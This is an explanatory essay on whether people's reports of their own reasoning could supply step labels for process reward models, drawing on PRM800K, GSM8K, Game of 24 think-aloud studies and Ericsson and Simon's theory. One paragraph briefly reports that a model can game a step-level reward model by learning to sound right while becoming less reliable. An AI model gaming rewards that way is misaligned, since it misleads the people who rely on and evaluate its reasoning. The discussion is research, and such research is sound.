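# Can people's reports of their own reasoning serve as labels for process supervision?

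## What is process supervision, and where would people's reports come in?

Process supervision trains an AI model with feedback on each step of its reasoning. Outcome supervision, the simpler alternative, gives feedback only on the final answer. Researchers have developed both mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mainly on mathematics, where a wrong step is comparatively easy to identify. For process supervision, someone or something must decide what a good step is. One conceivable basis for that decision is what people say about their own thinking, either aloud while they work or from memory afterward. Psychologists have collected such reports for decades, and have argued for about as long over how far to believe them.

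### How a language model writes out its reasoning

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once. With 3, 5, 6 and 8, one solution is 5 - 3 = 2, then 6 x 8 = 48, then 48 / 2 = 24. Psychologists and AI researchers both use the game. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) used it to test language models and split each solution into three equations. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues had 640 people play it while speaking their thoughts aloud.

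A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token according to how likely it is given all the text so far. The model doesn't have to show its working, but if it writes "6 x 8 = 48" before it answers, that line becomes part of the text so far, and the model can use the 48 when it chooses later tokens. The written steps leading to an answer are called a reasoning trace.

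*Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on reasoning traces, distinguishes models that reason before answering from models that answer first and explain afterwards. A trace written after the answer cannot have helped the model find it. Reasoning first lets a model break a hard problem into easier parts, though an early mistake can carry into later steps.

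### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Models can be trained to imitate human reasoning. People write out solutions, and training makes each token of a solution more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a form of process supervision because the model learns from every line, not just the last. However, this training doesn't distinguish good lines from bad ones, so it also makes any errors and detours in the solution more likely.

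Human text can also enter as step labels, which mark individual reasoning steps as, for example, correct, incorrect or neutral. The labeler usually judges a model's solution line by line instead of writing one. A second model, the process reward model (PRM), then learns from these labels to predict whether each step of a new solution is good. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for a PRM. It can rank candidate solutions to select the best, or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates solutions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

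Grading only final answers can miss errors in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared two models on grade-school word problems. One was trained only on final answers, though its prompt included five worked examples, and the other was trained to imitate human solutions. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the model that imitated human solutions. The raters disagreed often enough that the plausible ranges for those two figures overlap widely, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

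*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a PRM for harder competition problems on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. When the PRM chose among many candidate solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained on outcomes did worse on these problems and also on fresh exam questions in mathematics and science (63.8% against 72.9%). Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to step labels identifying where a solution went wrong, which a reward model has to infer when only the whole solution is labeled.

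This has not settled the matter in favour of process supervision. Chen and colleagues take the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned from outcome rewards, as a sign that PRMs are easier to game. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can game a PRM that rewards plausible-looking steps by learning to sound right while becoming less reliable. Labels are also expensive, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central difficulty with PRMs as getting dependable step labels without paying people to check everything. A cheap supply of human reasoning with the steps already spelled out would therefore be attractive if it were good enough to use as labels.

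### How a PRM scores a whole solution

A PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, given the problem and the steps so far. To compare whole solutions it needs one number for each, and Lightman and colleagues take the probability that every step is correct, which they compute by multiplying:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a PRM gives the three lines of the solution above 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. The solution's score is the product of these, about 0.92. If the PRM gave the middle line 0.30 instead, the score would drop to about 0.29, despite the high values for the other two lines. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same product in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. For reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the logarithm of each step's probability as that step's reward. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the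 rewards over a whole solution add up to the logarithm of the same score.

Multiplying step scores slightly penalises long solutions, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. Three steps at 0.95 each give a solution score of 0.86, and six give 0.74, though no step in the longer solution is any worse. Taking the minimum step score instead removes the penalty. The choice barely mattered in their tests, where results for every variant fell between 77.4% and 78.2%. Practice has since become less uniform, and *SPARE* (2025), a method for labelling steps automatically, keeps only the score of the last step. Transcripts of people thinking aloud tend to be longer than tidy solutions, so the length penalty may matter more for raw human reports than it did for polished model output.

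### One puzzle, three records

Suppose a player, Mira, has the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8. While she plays, she says, "Eight minus five, three. Three times six, eighteen. Plus the other three, twenty-one. No. Okay, six eights, forty-eight. Five minus three is two. Oh, forty-eight over two." She then writes down the finished solution. Ten minutes later someone asks how she did it, and she answers, "I saw I had to halve 48."

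Mira is invented, so we can stipulate what she actually thought. She multiplied 6 by 8 on a vague feeling that big numbers might help, subtracted 3 from 5 because those were the numbers left, and noticed the division only once she had 48 and 2. Nobody has such a record for a real person. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) state in *The validity of verbal protocols* that no perfectly valid and detailed measure of the underlying process exists.

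| Record | As a trace to copy, it would teach a model | With every step marked good, it would teach a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Finished solution: 5 - 3 = 2, 6 x 8 = 48, 48 / 2 = 24 | To write three correct lines, with no sign of how to find them | That all three moves are good ones here, which is right |
| Think-aloud transcript: 8 - 5 = 3, 3 x 6 = 18, 18 + 3 = 21, then a fresh start | To try something, compare it with 24 and begin again | That 8 - 5 = 3 is a good opening, which is wrong |
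| Retrospective account: "I saw I had to halve 48" | To announce the key idea before doing any work towards it | That halving 48 is good, with no label for getting the 48 or the 2 |

The opening move, 8 - 5 = 3, is hard to label even for a careful annotator. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves 3, 3 and 6, which can't be combined to make 24. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for the first major mistake, which includes any step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. By that rule, Mira's first move is a major mistake and everything after it is incorrect, so the three lines that solve the puzzle would get bad labels too. Under the instructions of Lightman and colleagues, the same move is neutral at best, since it is correct and easy to check but makes no progress. They chose to score neutral steps as positive, so the dead end would count as a good step.

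Some of this comes from an ambiguity in what a PRM is for. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM proper, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the literature sometimes uses one name for both. For example, the step 8 - 5 = 3 is correct arithmetic, but the player can't reach 24 from there without going back.

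### What can go wrong in a report

Mira's comments during the game are a concurrent report, or think-aloud, because she voices her thoughts as she has them and does not explain them. Wurgaft and colleagues asked their players to do this, saying everything that went through their minds. Her answer ten minutes later is a retrospective report, an account of her thinking given after the task is over. Ericsson and Simon (1980) base the distinction on memory in *Verbal Reports as Data*, the paper that did most to make the case for using such reports. A concurrent report gives information that the speaker is attending to at that moment, while a retrospective one depends on what she can still recall.

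If the experimenter interrupts Mira to ask why she is multiplying 6 by 8, her reply is an explanation, meaning a report, made during or after the task, that answers a request for reasons or justification. Ericsson and Simon are wary of such requests because, for many activities, people may not have access to their reasons. The question may also change her reasoning. To answer it, she might notice that 48 is twice 24 and look for a 2, which she would not otherwise have done. This is reactivity, a change in the reasoning, or in its speed or success, caused by having to report it. Plain thinking aloud can also be reactive, if only by slowing her down.

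Mira's retrospective sentence also contains both kinds of error that Russo and colleagues distinguish. It leaves out the false start with 8 - 5 (omission) and reports a plan to halve 48 that she never had (fabrication). They regard fabrication as usually more serious, because whoever analyses the report will treat the invented thought as real. Her think-aloud is also incomplete, since she never put the feeling about big numbers into words.

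If Mira believes what she says about the halving, she is confabulating, which means sincerely giving an account of her reasons that is false or has no basis in memory. If she made it up to look clever, she is lying. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, argues that confabulation should be defined by its lack of grounding rather than its falsity, because a person with no access to the relevant evidence may still say something true by accident. For example, another player might have planned to halve 48, forgotten doing so, and then given the same explanation as a guess.

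There is some reason to doubt Mira's statement that she saw 48 and looked for a way to halve it. That would be working backwards from the goal, which was rare in the recordings of Wurgaft and colleagues. Only 9% of 4,947 attempts contained a spoken subgoal of any kind, and hardly any of those involved division. This is weak evidence about any one player, because people may plan without saying so. Ericsson and Simon suggest a better test. They argue that a bare "yes" to the question of whether someone used subgoals proves little, but a specific subgoal that fits the other evidence is harder to explain away. Mira's subgoal is specific enough, but it doesn't fit her transcript, where the 2 appears before the "oh".

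### Soundness and veridicality

Two standards apply to a reported step. Soundness is whether the step is correct and useful, whoever took it. Veridicality is whether the report matches the thinking it describes. "I saw I had to halve 48" is sound, because halving 48 solves the puzzle, but not veridical. "Eight minus five, three" is veridical, because she did think it, but not sound. Her last remark, "forty-eight over two", meets both standards. If she later recalled having begun with 8 - 5 = 2, that report would meet neither.

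Soundness and veridicality call for different evidence. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can check whether a step in the Game of 24 is sound, without knowing anything about Mira. Checking whether her report is veridical requires evidence about her, such as recordings, timings and the order of her moves. Bortolotti makes a related point that explaining what led to a choice and justifying it are separate tasks, which succeed under different conditions. A PRM, as usually defined, estimates only soundness, meaning whether a step is correct given the problem and the earlier steps, and its formula doesn't include the person who produced the step. Veridicality can still matter in training, depending on what the report is for.

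A self-report could play three roles. First, it could be a trace to imitate, with Mira's transcript going into the training text as she spoke it. Only in this role might her dead end be useful, because the finished solution doesn't show her noticing that 21 is not 24 and starting over.

A person's report could also supply steps marked good. Someone would take the steps that a successful solver reports and label them all correct because she succeeded, without judging each one. Chen and colleagues observe that rule-based methods of automatic grading typically make a similar assumption, that a correct result implies correct reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues found that models regularly reach right answers through flawed steps. Mira also reaches the right answer, even though her first move is flawed.

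A report could also be a stated reason attached to a verdict. Some PRMs write a short critique before they score a step, and Zheng and colleagues give a training objective for them that includes a reference critique, which a person may supply. Mira might mark 8 - 5 = 3 as a bad step and add that it leaves 3, 3 and 6, which cannot make 24. This is a correct reason to reject the step, and a PRM could learn something from it. But it overstates her grounds for abandoning the step, because she tried only one way of combining those three numbers, got 21, and gave up.

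## What do existing step labels and reasoning datasets record?

The best-known human step labels are people's judgments of steps in solutions written by a language model. The labelers did not report how they would have solved the problem themselves or how they noticed an error. Some datasets contain reasoning written by people, but the writers were often explaining a solution to a reader. Only a few small datasets record what people said they were thinking during a task.

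### One judgment, several labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built one of the early sets of human step labels. Annotators saw a grade-school word problem, a human-written reference solution and a model's solution. They marked only the first major mistake, if there was one, and this determined the labels for all the steps.

Suppose a model's solution has seven steps and the annotator picks the third as the first mistake. This one judgment labels two steps correct and five incorrect, though the annotator may never have thought about steps four to seven. The dataset had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, an average of about six per judgment. Annotators could also find a mistake by comparing the model's solution with the reference solution, without working through the problem.

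Good annotators were hard to find. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed about the first mistake, and only 21 candidates got at least three out of four right. A second annotator labeled a fifth of the training problems. Four of the 21 annotators agreed with the second annotator less than 75% of the time, so the researchers discarded those four annotators' work. They also dropped problems that annotators had called ambiguous. Together, these exclusions removed about 20% of the data.

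The labels did help. The previous section's rates of flawed solutions, 11.4% after imitating human solutions and 19.8% after training on final answers, both come from choosing among a model's solutions by majority vote. When a PRM trained on the step labels chose among the imitation-trained model's solutions instead, the rate fell to 3.5%. But a reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

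### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more labels: 1,085,590 on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and cases that labelers couldn't complete left the roughly 800,000 labels that give PRM800K its name. The PRM behind the 78.2% result in the previous section was trained on these labels.

Labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions define a neutral step (0) as one that is reasonable in context, correct and limited to computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. Elsewhere in the same work, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral rather differently, as the label for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. Under the instructions, a correct step counts as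 negative if its computation is hard to verify, so an expert who truthfully reported a large mental leap could get a negative label for it.

Unlike the annotators at DeepMind, these labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues didn't want to steer them towards one route, but thought the answer would help them catch their own misunderstandings. Before the main phase, each labeler had to mark 30 screening questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers added further test questions in every round, which they used to remove labelers whose work had slipped and to prepare lessons on common mistakes. This screening and training pushes labelers towards a shared standard, which is sensible for judging steps but would be poorly suited to collecting people's own habits of thought.

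The labels also come from an unusual selection of solutions. In the main phase, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM scored highly, because those were the ones it could learn from. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of the labeled steps were correct. Labelers stopped at the first negative step.

One record in the released data concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model wrote that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, but the right-hand side is 320,000. The labeler gave the model's first two sentences a 0 and this one a -1. The record also includes an anonymous identifier for the labeler and the time spent, about four and a half minutes, but it has no field for the reason behind a label. The labeler may have found the error by multiplying out the right-hand side or by factoring 200,000 from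 scratch, and the label would be -1 in both cases.

### Steps that labelers wrote themselves

Both teams briefly asked labelers for something closer to their own reasoning. In the first phase of PRM800K, which supplied about 5% of the labels, the model generated several candidates for each step. If all of them were negative, the labeler could write a step instead, and the model would continue from there.

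This was slow. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress, and others went wrong so often that the labeler had to keep intervening. Many of the alternatives were also repetitive. For the second phase, Lightman and colleagues generated whole solutions in advance and removed the option to write steps.

Uesato and colleagues also had trouble when they asked annotators to correct the mistaken step. Some annotators put the result before the calculation, which is awkward for a language model because it would have to produce the result before writing any working. Others stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model was following a different, valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to measure agreement between written corrections, as they did for the choice of step.

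Both teams gave practical reasons for stopping these trials, and neither was testing whether a written step matched the labeler's thinking, so the trials were not failed tests of self-report. A labeler who repairs a model's solution also has to continue from where the model left off, though the labeler may have started the problem very differently.

### How people wrote the GSM8K solutions

The reference solutions in the DeepMind study, which its model also learned to imitate, came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that freelance writers, hired first directly and then through the data-labeling company Surge AI, wrote both the problems and the solutions. The writers could use their own style but were told to explain their work as much as possible.

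The solutions are therefore explanations for a reader. In one, the writer takes a whole line to work out that half of six people is three. An adult may well know this without deliberate thought, but a child following the solution might want to see the step. The writers also made up the problems, sometimes from a language model's suggestions, so they could plan the route to the answer before writing the question. Their solutions needn't include any search for a method or a dead end like Mira's.

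The writers did not produce all of the text in GSM8K solutions, either. Cobbe and colleagues used a mixture of fixed rules and a language model to generate the small annotations that mark where a model should use a calculator.

To check quality, Cobbe and colleagues had other workers solve every problem again, and repaired or discarded those where the final answers differed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. These checks are good evidence about the answers but weaker evidence about the steps, because a solution with a bad step and a correct answer would pass. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that subtle errors may be more common than the 1.7% suggests. The checks also don't test veridicality, because a second worker's answer can't show how the first worker thought.

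Solutions written for a reader can still be useful training data, whether or not they describe how anyone actually reasoned. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it learned to write out the solution first.

### How much do labelers agree?

A raw agreement rate can look better than it is. Two raters who approve nearly every solution will agree nearly all the time, even if they choose their few rejections at random. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

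κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the raters agreed and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how frequently each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Uesato and colleagues found 92% agreement about the first mistake in their training data, with a kappa of 0.915. They note that this is slightly inflated, because they had used the same doubly labeled problems to remove unreliable annotators. On the data for evaluating finished models, raters judged whether a whole solution was correct and agreed 87% of the time. The kappa was only 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

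Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the evaluation solutions all having correct answers. Any flaws in these solutions were easier to miss or dispute than the one clear mistake often found in a solution with a wrong answer. One annotator rejected a solution for having a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

The 3.5% error rate for the PRM's choices is an average over two raters, and it depends heavily on how their disagreements are counted. If a solution counts as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, the rate is 0.5%, or one of the about 200 solutions per model. If one rater is enough, it is 6.5%, or thirteen solutions. Reports from successful solvers would pose the same difficulty, since they too end in a correct answer but may contain a bad step.

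More recent projects have used software to label the steps and people to check a sample. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studied models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The language model QwQ-32B labeled nearly 110,000 steps with access to the correct final answer. The research team then labeled the steps of 50 attempts by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time. They reported no kappa. If the team approved steps about as often as QwQ-32B did, the two would agree roughly 54% of the time by chance, so 84% is a decent result, though the sample was small and the team was checking its own method.

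Kim and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B's ratings of 500 steps with those of a second language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The kappas they report measure agreement between the two models, not between people.

| Type of step | Steps compared | Agreement between the two models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search query | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

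On reasoning steps, the two models agreed 28 times out of 50, when chance would have given about 25. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds useful new information. They consider it a minor problem for their purposes, because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample and agreement was better on final answers and search queries, which matter most to their PRM. But reasoning steps are what matter to anyone who wants labels on thoughts, and a sample of 50 is too small to show much more than that agreement was poor.

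*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result in programming, where models read faulty code and write tests that expose the fault. The researchers inspected 450 step labels produced by software and corrected 46, or about 10%. Reviewing existing labels, rather than labeling from scratch, may have made them more inclined to agree. The two automatic methods behind their training labels were less consistent with each other, agreeing on every step in only 23,100 of 55,200 attempts. The researchers discarded the rest.

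### Why agreement does not show veridicality

All of these figures concern soundness. If two competent people independently reject the same step, their agreement is some evidence that the step is bad. That evidence is weaker if they relied on the same reference solution or learned the same rule from the same training material, but both can still examine the step itself.

Annotators can't check what a person was thinking when they solved a problem. A hundred annotators could rightly mark Mira's halving of 48 as a correct and useful step, though she never planned it. They have only the puzzle and her sentence, so they couldn't tell that she hadn't planned the step.

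Asking the annotators whether Mira really reasoned the way she described wouldn't fix this. They would have to guess from what seems natural. Since people often share ideas about how such puzzles are solved, the annotators would make similar guesses, and their agreement would be high whatever Mira had done.

Low agreement is not evidence about veridicality either. Annotators might disagree about whether 8 - 5 = 3 was a reasonable first step, even though her recording clearly shows that she said it. Two labelers who agree on a verdict may also have reached it differently. One might reject the factorisation of 200,000 after multiplying it out, and the other after noticing that it has too few fives.

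### Datasets of people's own reports

In the Visible Thoughts Project, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), which works on the risks of advanced AI, tried to pay people to write down their thoughts at scale. It wanted text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next, with the author's thoughts attached. MIRI hoped that a model trained on this data would produce readable thoughts before each piece of story, and that changing the thoughts would change the story.

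A full adventure would have about 1,000 steps, each with about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and $1 million for another hundred. It estimated that a skilled author would take two months to write one, and that authors would need to be fairly introspective about their own writing.

The announcement describes the thoughts authors should write both as "the sorts of things a human author would think" and as "things the dungeon master was thinking when constructing the story". An author could satisfy the first description by inventing plausible thoughts after writing the story, but only an accurate report of what they had thought would satisfy the second. MIRI did insist that the thoughts should help to produce the story and not merely explain it afterwards. Authors could also choose to record moments when they ran out of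 ideas and had to back up. In MIRI's own short sample, the thoughts are mostly tidy decisions, such as who is shouting and why, with no rejected alternatives.

To earn payment, a submission had to meet a quality standard that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, or his delegates would apply at their discretion. They could judge whether the thoughts were coherent and fitted the story, but they had no independent record of the author's thinking to compare the thoughts with.

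By January 2022, MIRI had accepted a partial adventure of 266 steps as an example for others. In 2023 it cut the rate for new work to $10 a step, and in May 2024 it closed the project. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had hoped to obtain a new kind of dataset and find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither had happened. The field had also changed, and data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be. This is evidence that such data is slow and expensive to produce, but it doesn't show whether the writers' reports were accurate.

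*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected much shorter reports from people shopping for themselves. Fifty-one people used Amazon with a browser plugin that recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. After certain kinds of action, the plugin had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up that asked them to explain what they had just done. The study recorded 28,904 actions and 604 reasons, or about one reason for every 48 actions.

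These reasons are explanations because the pop-up asks for them, but shoppers give them almost immediately and have had little time to forget. Unlike in most step labeling, soundness hardly applies because there is no correct product to choose, so the value of a reason depends mostly on whether it is true of the shopper. The data records what users answered when the pop-up asked why they acted, although Wang and colleagues present it as capturing why users act. The browsing record allows a partial check of these answers. If someone claims to have clicked on the cheapest kettle, the saved page shows whether it was the cheapest, but not whether they clicked on it because of the price.

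A cleaned version of this dataset has 5,856 actions but only 207 reasons, so *Customer-R1* (2025) used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the missing ones, based on the web page, the shopper's action and some real examples. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used the same model to write reasons for a separate set of 230,965 actions by real shoppers. Training data made this way combines real human actions with a model's guesses about the motives, which may be correct but which the shoppers did not report.

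Of these collections, the Game of 24 recordings by Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to a record of thinking in progress. Unlike GSM8K's solutions, they can contain abandoned attempts, which a writer explaining an answer has no reason to include.

The table compares these sources. In the first four rows, a model did the reasoning, so veridicality about a human solver doesn't arise.

| Data | Who reasoned | Who labeled or reported | When | What the researchers checked or judged |
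|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's first-mistake labels | A language model | A human annotator | After the model's solution | Whether annotators agreed on the first mistake |
| PRM800K | A language model | A human labeler | During the solution in phase 1, after it in phase 2 | Whether labelers matched the researchers' labels |
| PRO-Step labels | A language model | Another language model | After the full attempt | Whether the research team and a third model agreed |
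| Labels for bug-exposing tests | A language model | Software | After the full attempt | Whether the researchers would correct the labels |
| GSM8K solutions | The problem's writer | The same writer | While writing a solution for readers | Whether other workers got the same final answer |
| Visible Thoughts | The story's author | The same author | Before each piece of story, if the author followed the instructions | Whether the text met MIRI's quality standard |
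| OPeRA reasons | A shopper | The same shopper | Just after an action | Whether models could predict the shopper's actions and reasons |
| Game of 24 recordings | A player | The same player, aloud | During the game | Which moves and subgoals the players voiced |

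## Which thoughts can people report, and what do experts leave out?

Even the Game of 24 recordings are incomplete, because people can put only part of their thinking into words. Ericsson and Simon proposed a theory of which thoughts people can report. They treat thinking as a series of states, each with a little information in short-term memory, which holds whatever someone is attending to. They tentatively put its capacity at about four familiar items. People can report information while it is there, but new information soon displaces it. Only some of what they attended to passes into long-term memory, and they may not be able to recall it when asked later.

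Much mental work leaves only its result in short-term memory. People recognise a familiar word in perhaps a tenth of a second, without knowing which features of the letters they used. Similarly, adults remember that 3 plus 4 is 7 and don't work it out. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer and also leaves intermediate results that a person could report, such as the 3 to carry and the product 315. Ericsson and Simon expect the finest detail in short-term memory to be a step lasting a second or two.

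Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, printed what one person said while multiplying 36 by 24 without paper. Most of it is intermediate results. After "4 times 3 is 12", the speaker just says "14", without mentioning that they added the carried 2. Later the speaker says "144 plus 72", which would make 216, but the previous number was 720 and the final answer, 864, is right. The speaker was presumably lining up the columns and ignoring the zero. A labeler who took the line literally would mark it incorrect, although it may be a faithful report of a sound step.

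### Three levels of report

Ericsson and Simon sort reports by how much work the speaker has to do before speaking. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the speaker only has to say it. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as a mental image, and the speaker has to put it into words. At Level 3, the speaker has to select certain thoughts or produce information that the task didn't require. For example, drivers who have to report every hazard they notice must keep checking whether what they see counts as one.

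The table applies the levels to Mira's game with 3, 5, 6 and 8.

| What Mira has to report | Level | Extra work | Predicted effect on her reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six eights, forty-eight", which she is already saying to herself | 1 | None | None, and no loss of speed |
| An image of the numbers arranged in pairs | 2 | Finding words for it | Slower, but otherwise much the same, with some thoughts left unspoken |
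| Only those moments when she sets herself a subgoal | 3 | Checking each thought against the request | Possibly a different course |
| A reason for every move | 3 | Working out a reason if she didn't already have one | Probably a different course |

Plain thinking aloud involves only the first two levels, so it should slow people's thinking somewhat but not otherwise change it, and the studies that Ericsson and Simon reviewed mostly supported this. Asking people for reasons is more likely to change their thinking, though less so if they already have the reasons in mind. If Mira had already thought "48 is twice 24, so I need a 2", she could give that as her reason with little effect on her thinking.

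This makes the theory hard to test. One can say that a step Mira never mentions never entered her short-term memory, or, if a request for reasons doesn't affect her, that she must have had the reasons in mind. Ericsson and Simon admit that this is a "bootstrap operation", since they need a theory to interpret the reports and then use the reports to test the theory. A fair test needs evidence of which steps people were attending to that doesn't come from what they say. The amount of practice is a good candidate because an experimenter can control it.

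### Questions that supply their own answers

The theory also explains why a bare "yes" to a question about subgoals is weak evidence, since Mira could say it without consulting her memory. If the experimenter asked whether she had any subgoals, and which, she would have to name one, but she could also infer what sort of answer the experimenter hoped for. The best evidence would be a remark such as "I was trying to get to 12 first, so I could double it" in a report given without prompting about subgoals. All three replies logically convey the same information, but Ericsson and Simon rank them by how easily someone could give each one without remembering anything.

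Ericsson and Simon point out that researchers would not ask people to raise a hand when they had solved a problem without also asking for the solution. By the same reasoning, a form on which solvers tick "I worked backwards" or "I checked my result" would collect the weakest kind of report. It could also suggest those methods to solvers for the next problem.

A different weakness of general questions, such as "How did you do these?", is that people might answer by describing a procedure they know they follow, generalising from a few problems they remember, or redoing a problem in their heads and describing that. They might also describe how one ought to do such problems, which may have little to do with what they did. Ericsson and Simon prefer the approach of an older interview technique, in which pilots back from combat had to think of one particular occasion when they had felt disoriented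 and describe what they had seen, heard or felt.

People who write worked solutions for a dataset are usually explaining something like how to solve such problems in general, since no one asks them what they were thinking when they solved that particular problem.

### Why practice leaves less to report

With enough practice, people carry out a series of steps without attending to each one. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. A computer can interpret a program one instruction at a time, which is slow but lets a programmer inspect each result. Compiling translates the whole program in advance, so it runs much faster but is harder to inspect or change along the way. Ericsson and Simon estimate that practice typically speeds up a mental process about tenfold. Practice also keeps the intermediate results out of short-term memory, so people cannot report them.

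In 1935, Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same simple way. The solvers came to rely on the pattern, choosing the solution that fitted it when an anagram had two, but they didn't report noticing it. When the scrambling was more complex, and presumably took more deliberate work to undo, people did notice the pattern.

An experiment by Dean and Martin in 1966 comes closer to isolating the effect of practice. People memorised pairs of items after studying lists that offered a link between the two items in each pair. Most said afterwards that they had used at least one link. A group that went over the final pairs ten more times after mastering them reported significantly fewer links. They may have stopped using the links or forgotten having used them. Either way, reports collected after long practice are a poor guide to how people did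 the task at first.

The same thing may happen in arithmetic. In Dansereau's study of mental multiplication, two of the faster people gradually came to say aloud only the original problem and the intermediate results. They also said that putting everything into words interfered with retrieving what they needed. Two people are not much evidence, but their reports became less detailed, as the theory predicts.

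Ericsson and Simon note that people also tend to stop talking, or say less, when a problem takes up all their capacity, for instance while they are reorganising their whole view of it. In this case the thought does enter short-term memory, but the speaker has no capacity left to voice it. A think-aloud transcript is therefore likely to be thin both where the solver found the problem easiest and where they struggled most.

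People working on mechanical puzzles often say "Yep" or "Dammit" about attempts they never describe, so their speech gives a label for a step but not the step itself. These labels can still be reliable. When Ericsson studied a sliding-tile puzzle in the 1970s, players who undid a pair of moves always said something negative about those moves. A program that recorded both the moves and the speech could match each complaint to the step that provoked it.

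### How much surgeons leave out

Experts have had more practice than participants in laboratory experiments, so their reports should have the largest gaps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) tested this on surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for getting experts to describe the decisions and knowledge behind a skill as well as its visible actions.

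The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and transcribed what they said. They then interviewed the same three, first letting them recall the procedure freely, then prompting them with cognitive task analysis techniques. Three more surgeons went through an analysis of the procedure, and the researchers drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps to compare the transcripts against.

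While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. In the interviews, they recalled an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 after prompting, so they still left out about a third.

The researchers attribute the gaps to automatic knowledge. The lack of detail about how to perform an action fits that explanation well, since Ericsson and Simon expect people to have little access to the details of their own movements. But teachers also skip what they assume a trainee knows or can see, and a step that a surgeon demonstrated silently would presumably be missing from the transcript. Such omissions can't explain all the gaps, because the surgeons covered about 40% of the list while teaching and only slightly more, 44%, when they recalled the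 procedure freely in the interview.

The surgeons described another 11 steps when someone asked the right questions, so they must have had some access to this knowledge. They may have remembered these steps, or they may have imagined the operation and worked out what they would have to do at that point. Reconstructed steps could still be good advice, but they would be weaker evidence of what a surgeon was thinking during the operation.

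The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight because they come from three surgeons and one procedure. Chao's *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge* tested more widely whether the choice of method matters, using 24 people, four methods and three kinds of task. For debugging, think-aloud protocols drew out worse knowledge than interviews or induction, in which the researcher infers an expert's rules from example cases. For diagnosis and interpretation, the methods did not differ significantly, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

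### What counts as all the steps?

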